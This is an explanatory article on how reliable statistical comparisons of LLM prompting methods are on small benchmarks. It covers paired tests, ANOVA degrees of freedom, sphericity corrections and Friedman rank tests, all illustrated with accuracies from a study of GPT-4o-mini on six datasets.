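# Statistical reliability of small-benchmark comparisons between LLM prompting methods

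## What is being tested when one prompting method is said to beat another?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text in response to other text, called a prompt. A prompting method is a general way of asking the model to do a task. In zero-shot prompting, the simplest method, the prompt contains only an instruction and the question. Few-shot prompting adds solved examples before the question, so the model can infer the format and kind of answer the user wants. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. None of these methods changes the model, so they are easy to try, and researchers have compared them many times.

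To compare prompting methods, researchers usually pick one or a few models and a few datasets of questions with known answers, run every method on every dataset, and compare the percentages of correct answers. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, for example, covers six question-answering datasets. Researchers usually conclude that one method beats another, often a simpler baseline, or that the choice of method makes no difference. Either conclusion goes beyond the percentages, which would have been a little different with other questions or on a second attempt at the same ones. Researchers can use a statistical test to check whether a gap is larger than this chance variation would produce. Which sources of variation matter depends on what the claim covers, and papers often leave that unstated.

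*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared ten prompting configurations on six datasets, using 200 questions from each and a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One configuration was zero-shot prompting. Three were few-shot prompts with 100, 200 or 300 fixed examples. Three used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system picked the five solved examples most similar to each question from a pool of 100, 200 or 300. RAG normally adds outside documents to the prompt instead of solved examples. The remaining three used automatic prompt optimisation modelled on an earlier method, PE2, in which the model received questions it had got wrong and proposed better instructions, for up to three rounds.

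### From a grid of answers to a table of accuracies

Five things identify each graded answer in such a study: the method, the model, the dataset, the item (one question in a dataset) and the run (one repetition of the same evaluation, with a new random seed or a new sample of answers). Statisticians call these factors, and they call the values a factor takes its levels. Krazius and colleagues had ten levels of method, one of model and six of dataset, with 200 items per dataset and one run. That makes 10 × 1 × 6 × 200 × 1 = 12,000 answers, each scored 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

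The 12,000 ones and zeros are reported as averages. Averaging over the items in each dataset leaves sixty accuracies, one for each cell of the grid. A cell is one combination of levels, such as zero-shot prompting of GPT-4o-mini on one dataset. Averaging again over datasets leaves ten accuracies. The table gives results for zero-shot prompting and the largest version of each of the other methods.

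| Accuracy (%) | Zero-shot | Few-shot, 300 | RAG, 300 | PE2, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary Math QA (arithmetic) | 54.5 | 58.5 | 66.0 | 53.0 |
| Logical Fallacy Detection | 78.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 | 77.5 |
| Navigate (spatial reasoning) | 66.5 | 71.5 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 90.0 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 89.5 |
| Social IQA (social common sense) | 77.5 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
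| Fact Checker | 80.5 | 85.5 | 86.5 | 79.5 |
| Average | 74.5 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 74.0 |

Each round of averaging loses information. RAG with 300 examples leads zero-shot prompting by 3.8 points in the bottom row, but that lead is the mean of six gaps ranging from +11.5 points on arithmetic to −2.5 on BoolQ. Averaging over items also hides which questions each method got right. On Navigate, the few-shot prompts with 100 and 200 examples both scored 69.5%, or 139 correct answers out of 200. They could have got the same 139 questions right, or had as few as 78 correct answers in common. A good test needs this overlap, which the table doesn't show.

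Krazius and colleagues averaged over every coordinate except the run, since they evaluated each configuration only once. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero, but still list the lack of repeated runs as a limitation.

### Four claims of growing reach

"RAG with 300 examples beats zero-shot prompting" can mean at least four things.

- **On these items.** RAG answered more of these 1,200 questions correctly, 940 against 894.
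- **On similar items.** RAG would also answer more questions correctly if someone collected new ones of the same six kinds.
- **On other datasets.** RAG would do better on kinds of task that the study did not include.
- **On other models.** RAG would do better with models other than GPT-4o-mini.

The claim that one method beat another on these particular items can be checked by counting correct answers. Kotawala (2026) points out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that the gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test. This holds as long as the model would give the same answers again. If its answers vary from run to run, a single run only estimates each method's average performance on these questions, and the comparison has to account for the variation between runs.

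Broader claims have less evidence behind them. Krazius and colleagues have 1,200 items to support a claim about similar items, but only six datasets to support one about other datasets. They tested a single model, which gives no information about how much the gap between methods changes from model to model. They say that their findings describe this model and may not carry over to others.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two narrower targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. Evaluators generally report one percentage for both. The same percentage can estimate either one, but the margin of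 error is wider for generalized accuracy because it has to allow for the luck of which questions ended up in the benchmark.

Whether a difference is statistically significant can depend on whether the comparison concerns benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of its own work, some of the 22 models tested differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most evaluators use the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to the summary, this formula gives valid margins of error for generalized accuracy. Its margins are too wide for benchmark accuracy because they include variation from the choice of questions, which is irrelevant when only those questions are of interest.

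Claims about "similar items" assume that a benchmark's questions are a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the source of much current advice, states this assumption openly. Real benchmarks are rarely built that way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks and found that 17.1% chose at least some of their items at random, including 7.0% that chose all of them at random, while 27.0% relied at least partly on whatever data was at hand. For most benchmarks, then, "similar items" can only mean items that the same collection process would have produced, and readers have to judge how close those are to the questions that matter in use.

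Statisticians call a factor fixed if a claim concerns only the levels tested, and random if those levels represent a wider population. Items are fixed in a claim about benchmark accuracy and random in a claim about generalized accuracy. Datasets and models can also be either, depending on whether the claim extends beyond the ones tested.

The person making the claim chooses whether to treat the models as a random or a fixed factor, and the data do not settle that choice. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how this choice affects a result, using simulated data in which three LLMs grade 120 short texts by learners of English under four wordings of the instructions. For the same grades, a coefficient that measures how dependably they rank the texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.93 with the models as a random factor and 0.98 with the models as a fixed one. Kishore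 considers the higher figure legitimate only for the narrower claim about how this panel of three models judges, and asks authors to state which claim they are making. Papers on prompting methods would benefit from doing the same.

### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

Consider a single cell of the table. With 300 examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini answered 143 of the 200 Navigate questions correctly, or 71.5%. Another 200 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different percentage. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For right-or-wrong answers it is

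√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of items. Here √(0.715 × 0.285/200) comes to 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, in this case from 65.2% to 77.8%. If researchers repeatedly drew fresh sets of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The 95% describes this procedure, not the probability that the true accuracy lies between 65.2% and 77.8%.

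With 200 examples in the prompt instead of 300, the same model got 139 Navigate questions right, or 69.5%, with a standard error of 3.3 points. To judge whether the longer prompt is better, suppose first that the two prompts had been tested on separate sets of 200 questions. The standard error of the difference would then be √(3.2² + 3.3²), or about 4.6 points. The observed difference of 2.0 points would be 0.44 standard errors, a ratio statisticians call z.

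The p-value, calculated from z, is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the two methods were equally good. For z = 0.44 it is 0.66, so two equally good prompts would show a gap of two points or more about two times in three. Researchers fix a significance threshold in advance, nearly always 0.05, and call a difference significant if p falls below it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that a difference passes the 0.05 threshold exactly when its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The interval here runs from −6.9 to +10.9 points, which includes zero, so the difference is not significant.

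People often misread a p-value of 0.66 as a 66% probability that the prompts are equally good, or a tiny p-value as proof of a large difference. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. A confidence interval shows how large the difference could be. An interval from −6.9 to +10.9 points leaves room for a substantial advantage in either direction, which "not significant" alone does not show.

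An interval also reflects only the sources of random variation included in its calculation. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a study of few-shot prompting, reports 95% intervals based on the variation between random seeds. These intervals indicate how much the score might change if someone repeated the experiment on the same questions, but not how much it might change on new ones. The reader sees the same "±" in both cases. Wang (2025) gives an example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. One model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each model gives the same answers every time it is run. Repeated runs would show no variation, but a new set of 100 questions would typically change each score by about five, so the result does not establish that the second model is better.

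### Comparing two methods on the same items

The two Navigate prompts were tested on the same 200 questions, and nearly every paper of this kind likewise tests its methods on a shared set. This allows a paired comparison, which measures the difference between the two methods on each question.

The gain comes from the fact that some questions are hard for everyone. If chance puts many hard questions into the dataset, both methods score low and the difference between them barely moves. Write A and B for the two methods' scores on an item. The variance of their difference is

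Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the standard error of the average difference is the square root of this quantity divided by n. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the methods tend to succeed on the same items, and whatever they share in this way drops out. An unpaired analysis leaves the last term out and treats the shared difficulty as noise. Miller called the reduction "free", since it needs no new data, and recommended that researchers work with question-level differences whenever two models have answered the same questions. He meant the advice for competing prompts as well as competing models.

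With right-or-wrong scoring the calculation comes down to two counts. A discordant item is one that one method answers correctly and the other does not. Let b be the number that only method A gets right and c the number that only method B gets right. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), which compares several methods with direct questioning, has more memorable names: relative to the simpler method, the newer one has "fixed" some questions and "broken" others. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n. *FutureBench* (2026) applies this formula to its comparison of four prompts on 902 shared items. The standard error of the difference is

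√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, goes with these counts. If the two methods are equally good, a discordant item is as likely to favour one as the other, and b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The surplus of heads over tails, b − c, then has mean zero and standard deviation √(b + c), which gives

z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

A z value beyond 1.96 in either direction corresponds to p below 0.05. The formula leaves out items that both methods got right or both got wrong. When b + c is small, the bell curve behind z is a poor approximation. The exact version of the test avoids this problem by adding up the coin-toss probabilities directly.

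Krazius and colleagues used the exact version. They report p = 0.219 for the few-shot prompt with 300 examples against the one with 200 on Navigate. The paper doesn't report b and c, but they can be recovered from the p-value and the accuracies. The accuracies imply that b − c = 143 − 139 = 4. Counts of 4 and 0 would give p = 0.125, counts of 6 and 2 would give 0.289, and only 5 and 1 give 0.219. So the longer prompt got five questions right that the shorter one got wrong, and the shorter prompt got one right that the longer one got wrong. On the other 194, both prompts were right or both were wrong.

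| Navigate, 300 v 200 examples (difference 2.0 points) | Standard error | z | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 4.6 points | 0.44 | 0.66 | −6.9 to +10.9 |
| Paired | 1.2 points | 1.63 | 0.10 (exact: 0.22) | −0.4 to +4.4 |

Neither analysis finds a significant difference, but the paired interval nearly rules out a gap above four or five points, while the unpaired interval is compatible with a gap of ten. To get the paired precision with separate sets of questions, Krazius and colleagues would have needed about 2,800 questions for each prompt, about 14 times as many as they used.

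This pair is an extreme case, two versions of one method that differ in the number of examples. Gains are smaller for less similar competitors. Over 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a paired test needs a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired formula. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula in fact assumes a paired analysis.)

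The gap between the two paired p-values in the table, 0.10 and 0.22, shows that the bell curve is a poor approximation with six discordant items. Bowyer and colleagues argue that this problem is general. The central limit theorem, the CLT of their title, justifies the bell curve for large samples. In their simulations, intervals based on the theorem were too narrow for small benchmarks. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single model's accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time. For a paired comparison with few discordant items, the exact test is safer, and software computes it instantly.

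Two comparisons can show the same accuracy gap but provide evidence of quite different strength. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), Gemini and Grok classified the same 546 patient descriptions. Gemini alone was right on 17 and Grok alone on 6, a difference of 11 items, or 2.0 percentage points, the same percentage-point gap as on Navigate. The exact p-value is 0.035, which is below the threshold, at least before correcting for the paper's other comparisons. This comparison is between models rather than prompting methods, but the calculation is the same.

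A table of accuracies gives b − c but not b + c, so readers usually cannot run the paired test themselves. In the table by Krazius and colleagues, the largest lead over zero-shot prompting is on Elementary Math QA, where RAG with 300 examples got 132 questions right against 109, a difference of 23. The number of discordant items could be anything from 23, if RAG answered correctly every question that zero-shot prompting did, to 159, if the two methods disagreed as much as their accuracies permit. The value of z could therefore be as high as 4.8 or as low as 1.8. An unpaired test gives 2.4, and the paired value will be higher if the two methods tend to succeed on the same questions, as methods running on the same model normally do.

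Krazius and colleagues tested the best configuration on each dataset against the runner-up. In six of these eight comparisons, the two scores differed by a single item, and the exact test then gives p = 1 regardless of the number of discordant items. Their finding of "no significant differences" therefore applies only to winners and runners-up. It doesn't show whether any method beats the zero-shot baseline, a comparison for which they reported no test.

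Later work keeps Miller's core advice and makes it more specific. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends confidence intervals on within-item differences and warns against checking by eye whether the error bars of two separate scores overlap. That check does not account for how many questions the prompts disagree on. The Navigate prompts' separate intervals extend more than six points to either side and overlap almost completely, and they would be the same if the prompts had disagreed on 60 questions instead of six.

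Wang distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to the model's varying answers to the same question. Pairing reduces the first kind, and averaging over repeated answers reduces the second. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach p = 0.05 in an unpaired test and by about 8 in a paired one. Averaging over many answers per problem lowers the required difference to 2 to 4 points.

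A McNemar test on one dataset treats the items as random and the dataset and model as fixed, so it supports a claim only about similar items, however precise the test is. To support claims about prompting methods in general, researchers analyze the table of accuracies, commonly with analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the differences between methods with the leftover variation among the table's cells.

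### How many papers test at all

Most papers that introduce a benchmark compare results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 16.0% used either. In September 2026, Arawjo cited this figure as evidence that statistics is an afterthought in AI evaluation.

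The 16% figure is only a rough guide to research on prompting, since the review left out papers that compare methods on existing benchmarks. The coding also involved some judgement. On the 46 papers that two reviewers coded independently, their agreement over the whole questionnaire was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The figure probably overstates how common sound testing is, because it counts any estimate of uncertainty, including intervals that reflect only repeated runs and ignore the choice of questions.

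## How does ANOVA of benchmark scores work, and why does it leave so few error degrees of freedom?

ANOVA compares the differences between group averages with the leftover scatter in the data. Here each prompting method is a group and each accuracy in the grid is one observation. ANOVA doesn't use the results on individual questions, so a grid of sixty cells provides sixty observations, whether the accuracies came from 12,000 answers or 12 million.

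### Six scores, two error degrees of freedom

Six scores are enough to show every step of an ANOVA. The scores here come from two methods, zero-shot prompting and RAG with 300 examples, on three of the datasets that Krazius and colleagues used.

| Accuracy (%) | Zero-shot | RAG, 300 | Dataset mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary Math QA | 54.5 | 66.0 | 60.25 |
| Logical Fallacy Detection | 78.0 | 85.5 | 81.75 |
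| Navigate | 66.5 | 66.0 | 66.25 |
| Method mean | 66.33 | 72.50 | 69.42 |

RAG leads by 6.2 points on average. ANOVA starts from a model of how each score comes about. In LibreTexts' *Two-Factor ANOVA model with n = 1 (no replication)*, a page from a free online textbook library, the model is

Y_ij = μ + α_i + β_j + ε_ij.

Y_ij is the score of method i on dataset j, and μ is the mean of all the scores. The main effect of method i, α_i, is its average score over the datasets minus μ. The main effect of dataset j, β_j, is the average score on that dataset minus μ, and ε_ij is what remains of the score. The test assumes that the ε_ij are independent draws from a single normal distribution. Its null hypothesis is that every α_i is zero.

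For the six scores, μ is 69.42. The main effect of RAG is +3.08 and that of zero-shot prompting is −3.08. Elementary Math QA, the hardest dataset, has an effect of −9.17. The ANOVA model therefore predicts a score of 69.42 − 3.08 − 9.17 = 57.17 for zero-shot prompting on Elementary Math QA. The actual score was 54.5, so the residual is 54.5 − 57.17 = −2.67. The other five residuals are calculated the same way.

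| Residual | Zero-shot | RAG, 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary Math QA | −2.67 | +2.67 |
| Logical Fallacy Detection | −0.67 | +0.67 |
| Navigate | +3.33 | −3.33 |

The next step is to measure how much variation belongs to each part. With a methods and b datasets, the three sums of squares are

SS(method) = b × Σ (method mean − overall mean)²

SS(dataset) = a × Σ (dataset mean − overall mean)²

SS(error) = Σ (residual)².

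Here they come to 57.0, 492.3 and 37.3, and they add up to the total variation of the six scores around their mean.

A sum of squares grows with the number of terms in it, so ANOVA divides each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information it contains. The two methods have one degree of freedom, because if one lies 3.08 above the mean, the other must lie 3.08 below. The six residuals have two degrees of freedom, because every row and column of the residual table adds up to zero. Given the −2.67 and the −0.67 in the zero-shot column, the other four cells can be calculated.

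In general, a × b scores contain ab degrees of freedom. The overall mean takes up one, the methods a − 1 and the datasets b − 1. What remains is

ab − 1 − (a − 1) − (b − 1) = (a − 1)(b − 1).

These are the error degrees of freedom. Dividing SS(error) by them gives the error term, the variation against which the test judges the methods:

F = [SS(method)/(a − 1)] / [SS(error)/((a − 1)(b − 1))].

For the six scores, F is 57.0 divided by 18.7, or 3.06. If the two methods were equally good, the numerator and denominator would both estimate the same variance, and a large F would be unusual. The F needed to reach p = 0.05 depends on the degrees of freedom. With one for the methods and two for error, it is 18.5. An F of 3.06 gives p = 0.22.

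The threshold is so high because two error degrees of freedom give a very rough estimate of a variance. RAG's three leads could easily have been close together by luck, which would have made the error term tiny and F enormous, so the threshold has to allow for that. With plenty of error degrees of freedom, it would fall to 3.84, the square of the familiar 1.96. When there are only two methods, F is the square of the statistic in a paired t-test on the dataset-by-dataset differences, so a threshold of 18.5 means that the average lead must be 4.3 standard errors instead of about two. With the same residuals, RAG would have needed an average lead of 15.2 points.

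Adding questions to each dataset would not add error degrees of freedom. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, the standard reference on such tests in machine learning, stresses that the sample size is the number of datasets, not the number of items in them. If Krazius and colleagues had put 20,000 questions into each dataset instead of 200, each accuracy would have been more precise, but a comparison of two methods on three datasets would still have had two error degrees of freedom.

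### Adding a third factor

Many studies also vary the model. *Analysis of Two-factor Designs*, a page of teaching notes, lists the rules for counting degrees of freedom in such designs. A main effect has one fewer degree of freedom than the factor has levels. An interaction, the extent to which one factor's effect changes with the level of another, has the product of the two factors' degrees of freedom. The rest of the total are error degrees of freedom.

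Suppose researchers try two methods on two datasets with two models. This gives eight scores, which have seven degrees of freedom around their mean. The main effects of method, dataset and model use one each, which leaves four for error. The researchers may also want to allow for the better method depending on the dataset or on the model, and for some models suiting some datasets. These three two-way interactions use one degree of freedom each, which leaves one for error. For factors with a, b and c levels, the error degrees of freedom are abc − a − b − c + 2 with main effects alone and (a − 1)(b − 1)(c − 1) with all two-way interactions.

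| Design (methods × datasets × models) | Scores | Effects in the ANOVA | Error degrees of freedom | F needed for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 | 6 | Main effects | 2 | 18.5 |
| 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 | Main effects | 4 | 7.7 |
| 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 | Main effects and two-way interactions | 1 | 161 |
| 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 | Main effects | 7 | 5.6 |
| 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 | Main effects and two-way interactions | 2 | 18.5 |
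| 4 × 6 | 24 | Main effects | 15 | 3.3 |

The F threshold for the same eight scores can thus be 7.7 or 161, depending on which effects the researchers include in the model. One method's average lead over the other would have to be 2.8 standard errors in the first case and 12.7 in the second. No realistic prompting experiment will produce an F of 161. When researchers fit all two-way interactions to a 2 × 2 × 2 grid and report no significant effect of prompting, their test had almost no chance of finding one.

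Running every cell of an I × J grid K times would add IJ(K − 1) error degrees of freedom, according to McMaster University's *Degrees of Freedom For a Factorial ANOVA*. But repeated runs of the same questions only measure how much the model's answers vary from run to run.

### Where the interactions go

RAG's lead over zero-shot prompting in the six-score grid was 11.5 points on arithmetic, 7.5 on logical fallacies and −0.5 on Navigate. Similar solved examples may help with arithmetic but not with spatial reasoning, or RAG may help equally on every task and the differences may come from which questions the researchers happened to pick. ANOVA cannot separate these explanations here because one score per cell is not enough to estimate both the interaction between method and task and the error variance, as Song explains in the university lecture notes *Two-Factor Studies with One Case per Treatment*.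 A model that includes the interaction fits every score perfectly and leaves zero degrees of freedom for error.

The usual way out is to leave the interaction out of the model and let its variation count as error. According to LibreTexts, the expected size of the error term is then

σ² + Σ (αβ)_ij² / ((a − 1)(b − 1)),

where σ² is the variance of the random noise and (αβ)_ij is the interaction in each cell. If there is no interaction, the second part vanishes and the error term estimates pure noise. If there is one, it inflates the error term and pushes F down. *Randomized Block Designs*, a chapter of another online textbook, calls the two components "confounded", since no calculation on a single score per cell can pull them apart.

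The same holds for the three-factor designs. The error term contains all the interactions if the model has only main effects, and it still contains the three-way interaction if the model also includes the two-way interactions.

An ANOVA of main effects therefore assumes that treatments have the same effect in every block, according to course notes from the University of Texas at Austin. Here the treatments are prompting methods and the blocks are datasets. This is a strong assumption for prompting. Researchers often try a method because they expect it to help with some tasks more than others, and a dataset on which every method scores 90% leaves little room for improvement.

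The statistician John Tukey devised a partial check for interaction. It checks for one pattern, in which the interaction is proportional to the product of the two main effects, so that the methods differ more on the harder datasets or more on the easier ones. The test uses only one degree of freedom, but even that may be too many in a small grid. A LibreTexts example analyzes car insurance premiums in six cities, one for each combination of three sizes and two regions. City size has a clear effect, with F = 93 against a threshold of 19. The residual sum of squares is 100 on two degrees of freedom. Tukey's term accounts for 87.1 of it, leaving 12.9 on one degree of freedom. The F for interaction is 6.8 against a threshold of 161.4, with p = 0.23. The textbook's conclusion that there is no significant interaction is correct, but with only one error degree of freedom, the test had almost no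 chance of finding one.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Small Experiments* lists some remedies for designs with one observation per cell. Researchers can use the main-effects model if they know in advance that the interaction is negligible, or look for a transformation of the scores, such as a logarithm, that removes it. Neither remedy restores the missing degrees of freedom, and according to the notes, confidence intervals may be wide and the tests weak.

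### The whole table

Krazius and colleagues drew their solved examples from questions outside the test sets, so no configuration was built using test items. For the PE2-style optimisation, they split these examples in half, using one half to find errors and the other to choose among the rewritten prompts. The full table lists the number of examples available to each configuration.

| Accuracy (%) | Elementary Math QA | Logical Fallacy Detection | Navigate | BoolQ | Social IQA | Fact Checker | Average |
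|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.5 | 78.0 | 66.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 80.5 | 74.5 |
| Few-shot, 100 | 62.5 | 81.5 | 69.5 | 88.5 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 76.9 |
| Few-shot, 200 | 60.5 | 85.0 | 69.5 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
| Few-shot, 300 | 58.5 | 80.0 | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.0 | 85.5 | 76.9 |
| RAG, 100 | 60.5 | 79.0 | 64.0 | 89.5 | 77.0 | 84.5 | 75.8 |
| RAG, 200 | 65.5 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 74.5 | 86.5 | 77.3 |
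| RAG, 300 | 66.0 | 85.5 | 66.0 | 87.5 | 78.5 | 86.5 | 78.3 |
| PE2, 100 | 51.5 | 77.5 | 69.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 74.1 |
| PE2, 200 | 56.0 | 75.0 | 66.5 | 88.5 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 74.3 |
| PE2, 300 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 66.0 | 89.5 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 74.0 |

Each of the four methods has the best score on at least one dataset. RAG scores best on arithmetic and logical fallacies, few-shot prompting on Navigate, zero-shot prompting on BoolQ, and PE2 on Social IQA, while few-shot prompting and RAG tie on Fact Checker. Krazius and colleagues conclude that people should choose a method to suit the task. They tested each dataset's winner against its runner-up but did not test all the scores together, so the ANOVAs below are calculated from their table.

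Take one version of each method, the largest, which gives four methods on six datasets.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 75.1 | 3 | 25.0 | 2.89 |
| Dataset | 2,521.5 | 5 | 504.3 | |
| Error | 130.1 | 15 | 8.7 | |
| Total | 2,726.7 | 23 | | |

The F of 2.89, on 3 and 15 degrees of freedom, is below the 5% threshold of 3.29 (p = 0.07), so the four methods do not differ significantly at that level.

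Much of the error term looks like interaction. The RAG scores alone account for 56% of it, because RAG does far better than its average on arithmetic and worse than its average on Navigate and BoolQ. The four methods span 13 points on arithmetic, the hardest dataset, but only 2.5 on BoolQ, the easiest. Tukey's test is designed to detect this pattern, and it leaves 14 error degrees of freedom here, more than in the six-city example. It gives F = 4.59 against a threshold of 4.60, so p is just above 0.05. The assumption that the methods differ by the same amount on every dataset is therefore doubtful.

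The result also depends heavily on one dataset, Elementary Math QA, which accounts for about half of the variation between methods within datasets. Without it, F falls to 1.48 and p rises to about 0.27.

### Leaving the datasets out

A one-way ANOVA could also compare the four methods using the same 24 scores, ignoring which dataset each score came from. The variation between datasets then becomes part of the error term. The error sum of squares rises from 130.1 to 2,651.5 and the error degrees of freedom from 15 to 20, so the error mean square rises from 8.7 to 132.6. F drops to 0.19 and p rises to 0.90.

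The second analysis is much worse than the first, even though it has more error degrees of freedom. It compares gaps of up to four points between methods with gaps of thirty points between arithmetic and reading questions, which don't measure the effect of prompting. An unpaired comparison of two methods that answered the same items has the same problem, except that here the shared difficulty belongs to whole datasets. The result, p = 0.90, is not good evidence that the methods are equivalent, because the p-value would be almost as high if RAG's average lead were real and would hold up on any number of further datasets.

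### More configurations, no more datasets

With all ten configurations, the error degrees of freedom rise to 9 × 5 = 45, and the ANOVA gives F = 2.34 and p = 0.03. The effect of prompting now appears significant, but the extra 30 degrees of freedom came from adding more versions of the same methods, and there are still only six datasets.

The p-value of 0.03 assumes sphericity, which means that the difference between two configurations' scores varies across datasets by the same amount for every pair. Demšar considers sphericity more important than normality, the other assumption that benchmark scores are likely to violate, and warns that researchers cannot take sphericity for granted. The assumption looks implausible in this table because there is no reason why the difference between two versions of PE2 should vary as much across datasets as the difference between PE2 and RAG.

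Statisticians measure the departure from sphericity with the Greenhouse–Geisser epsilon, which is 1 when sphericity holds, and correct the test by multiplying both degrees of freedom by it. For the ten configurations, epsilon is 0.22, which cuts the error degrees of freedom from 45 to about 10 and raises p from 0.03 to 0.15. For the four methods, epsilon is 0.48, which cuts them from 15 to about 7 and raises p from 0.07 to 0.13. The corrected values are approximate because six datasets give only a rough estimate of epsilon, but neither ANOVA provides much evidence of a difference after the correction.

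Some published work does make this adjustment. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) compares four language models trained to recognise arguments in text and reports F(3, 864) = 69.47, with an epsilon of 0.56 and a corrected p-value below 0.05. The numbers in brackets are the degrees of freedom for the effect and for error. The 864 is 3 × 288, because Feger and colleagues trained the models on each of 17 datasets, tested them on each of the 17, and treated the 289 pairs of training and test data as separate subjects. An ANOVA can therefore have hundreds of error degrees of freedom even when it uses only 17 datasets. The correction adjusts for unequal variation between the models, but not for the overlap between pairs, since each dataset appears in 33 of the 289.

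### Ranks instead of scores

Demšar advises researchers who compare several methods on several datasets to replace ANOVA with the Friedman test, which uses ranks instead of scores. On each dataset, the best method gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, and tied methods each get the average of their ranks. If the methods are equally good, their average ranks across datasets should be about the same.

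| Rank | Zero-shot | Few-shot, 300 | RAG, 300 | PE2, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary Math QA | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Logical Fallacy Detection | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Navigate | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Social IQA | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fact Checker | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Average rank | 2.67 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 3.17 |

With k methods, N datasets and average ranks R_j, the test statistic is

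χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [Σ R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4].

Friedman's χ² is 3.0 here, or 3.1 with a correction for ties, and p is about 0.4. Demšar recommends the usual approximation for the p-value only with more than ten datasets and more than five methods, and this grid has six datasets and four methods. Demšar prefers a refinement by Iman and Davenport that converts χ² into an F with the same degrees of freedom as the ANOVA. That F is 1.0, and p is again about 0.4.

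Demšar gives several reasons for preferring ranks. A three-point gain may not mean the same thing on a hard dataset as on an easy one, so averaging the two is questionable. An average also lets an excellent result on one dataset make up for mediocre results on the others. Ranks avoid both problems and do not require the scores to satisfy normality or sphericity. Testing for normality first offers little reassurance, because such tests rarely detect non-normality in small samples, where normality matters.

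In the table, Elementary Math QA dominates the ANOVA but has the same influence as every other dataset in the Friedman test. However, ranking the scores also discards information that most readers would want to keep. RAG beats few-shot prompting by 7.5 points (15 questions) on arithmetic, while RAG and PE2 beat it by half a point (one question in 200) on Social IQA. The Friedman test treats both as a simple win. Social IQA therefore counts as much as a dataset on which the methods really differ, even though all four are within two questions of one another on it.

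Rank-based tests are especially weak when there are few datasets. To compare two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which ranks the differences between their scores by size. With six datasets, the test can reach p = 0.05 only if one method wins on all six, and with five it cannot reach that level at all. If a Friedman test finds a difference among four methods on six datasets, Demšar's follow-up test for particular pairs requires their average ranks to differ by 1.9 places out of a possible three. The largest gap in the table, between RAG and PE2, is 1.2.

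In ordinary use, the two tests seldom disagree. Demšar cites Milton Friedman's 1940 comparison of them on 56 datasets, in which they gave the same result at the 0.05 level in 50 cases. Only ANOVA found a significant difference in two cases, and only the Friedman test did in four. For the four prompting methods, too, both p-values are above 0.05. But the difference between 0.07 and 0.4 matters if p-values are read as a measure of the strength of evidence. It comes almost entirely from whether RAG's large gain on arithmetic should count for more than its small loss on BoolQ.

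### Checking a printed ANOVA

Readers can check an ANOVA from a paper's description of its design. They count the scores, subtract one, and then subtract the degrees of freedom of each effect in the model. The result is the error degrees of freedom, which should equal the second number in brackets after F. They can then calculate the p-value from F and both degrees of freedom with the spreadsheet function F.DIST.RT, and compare it with the one in the paper.

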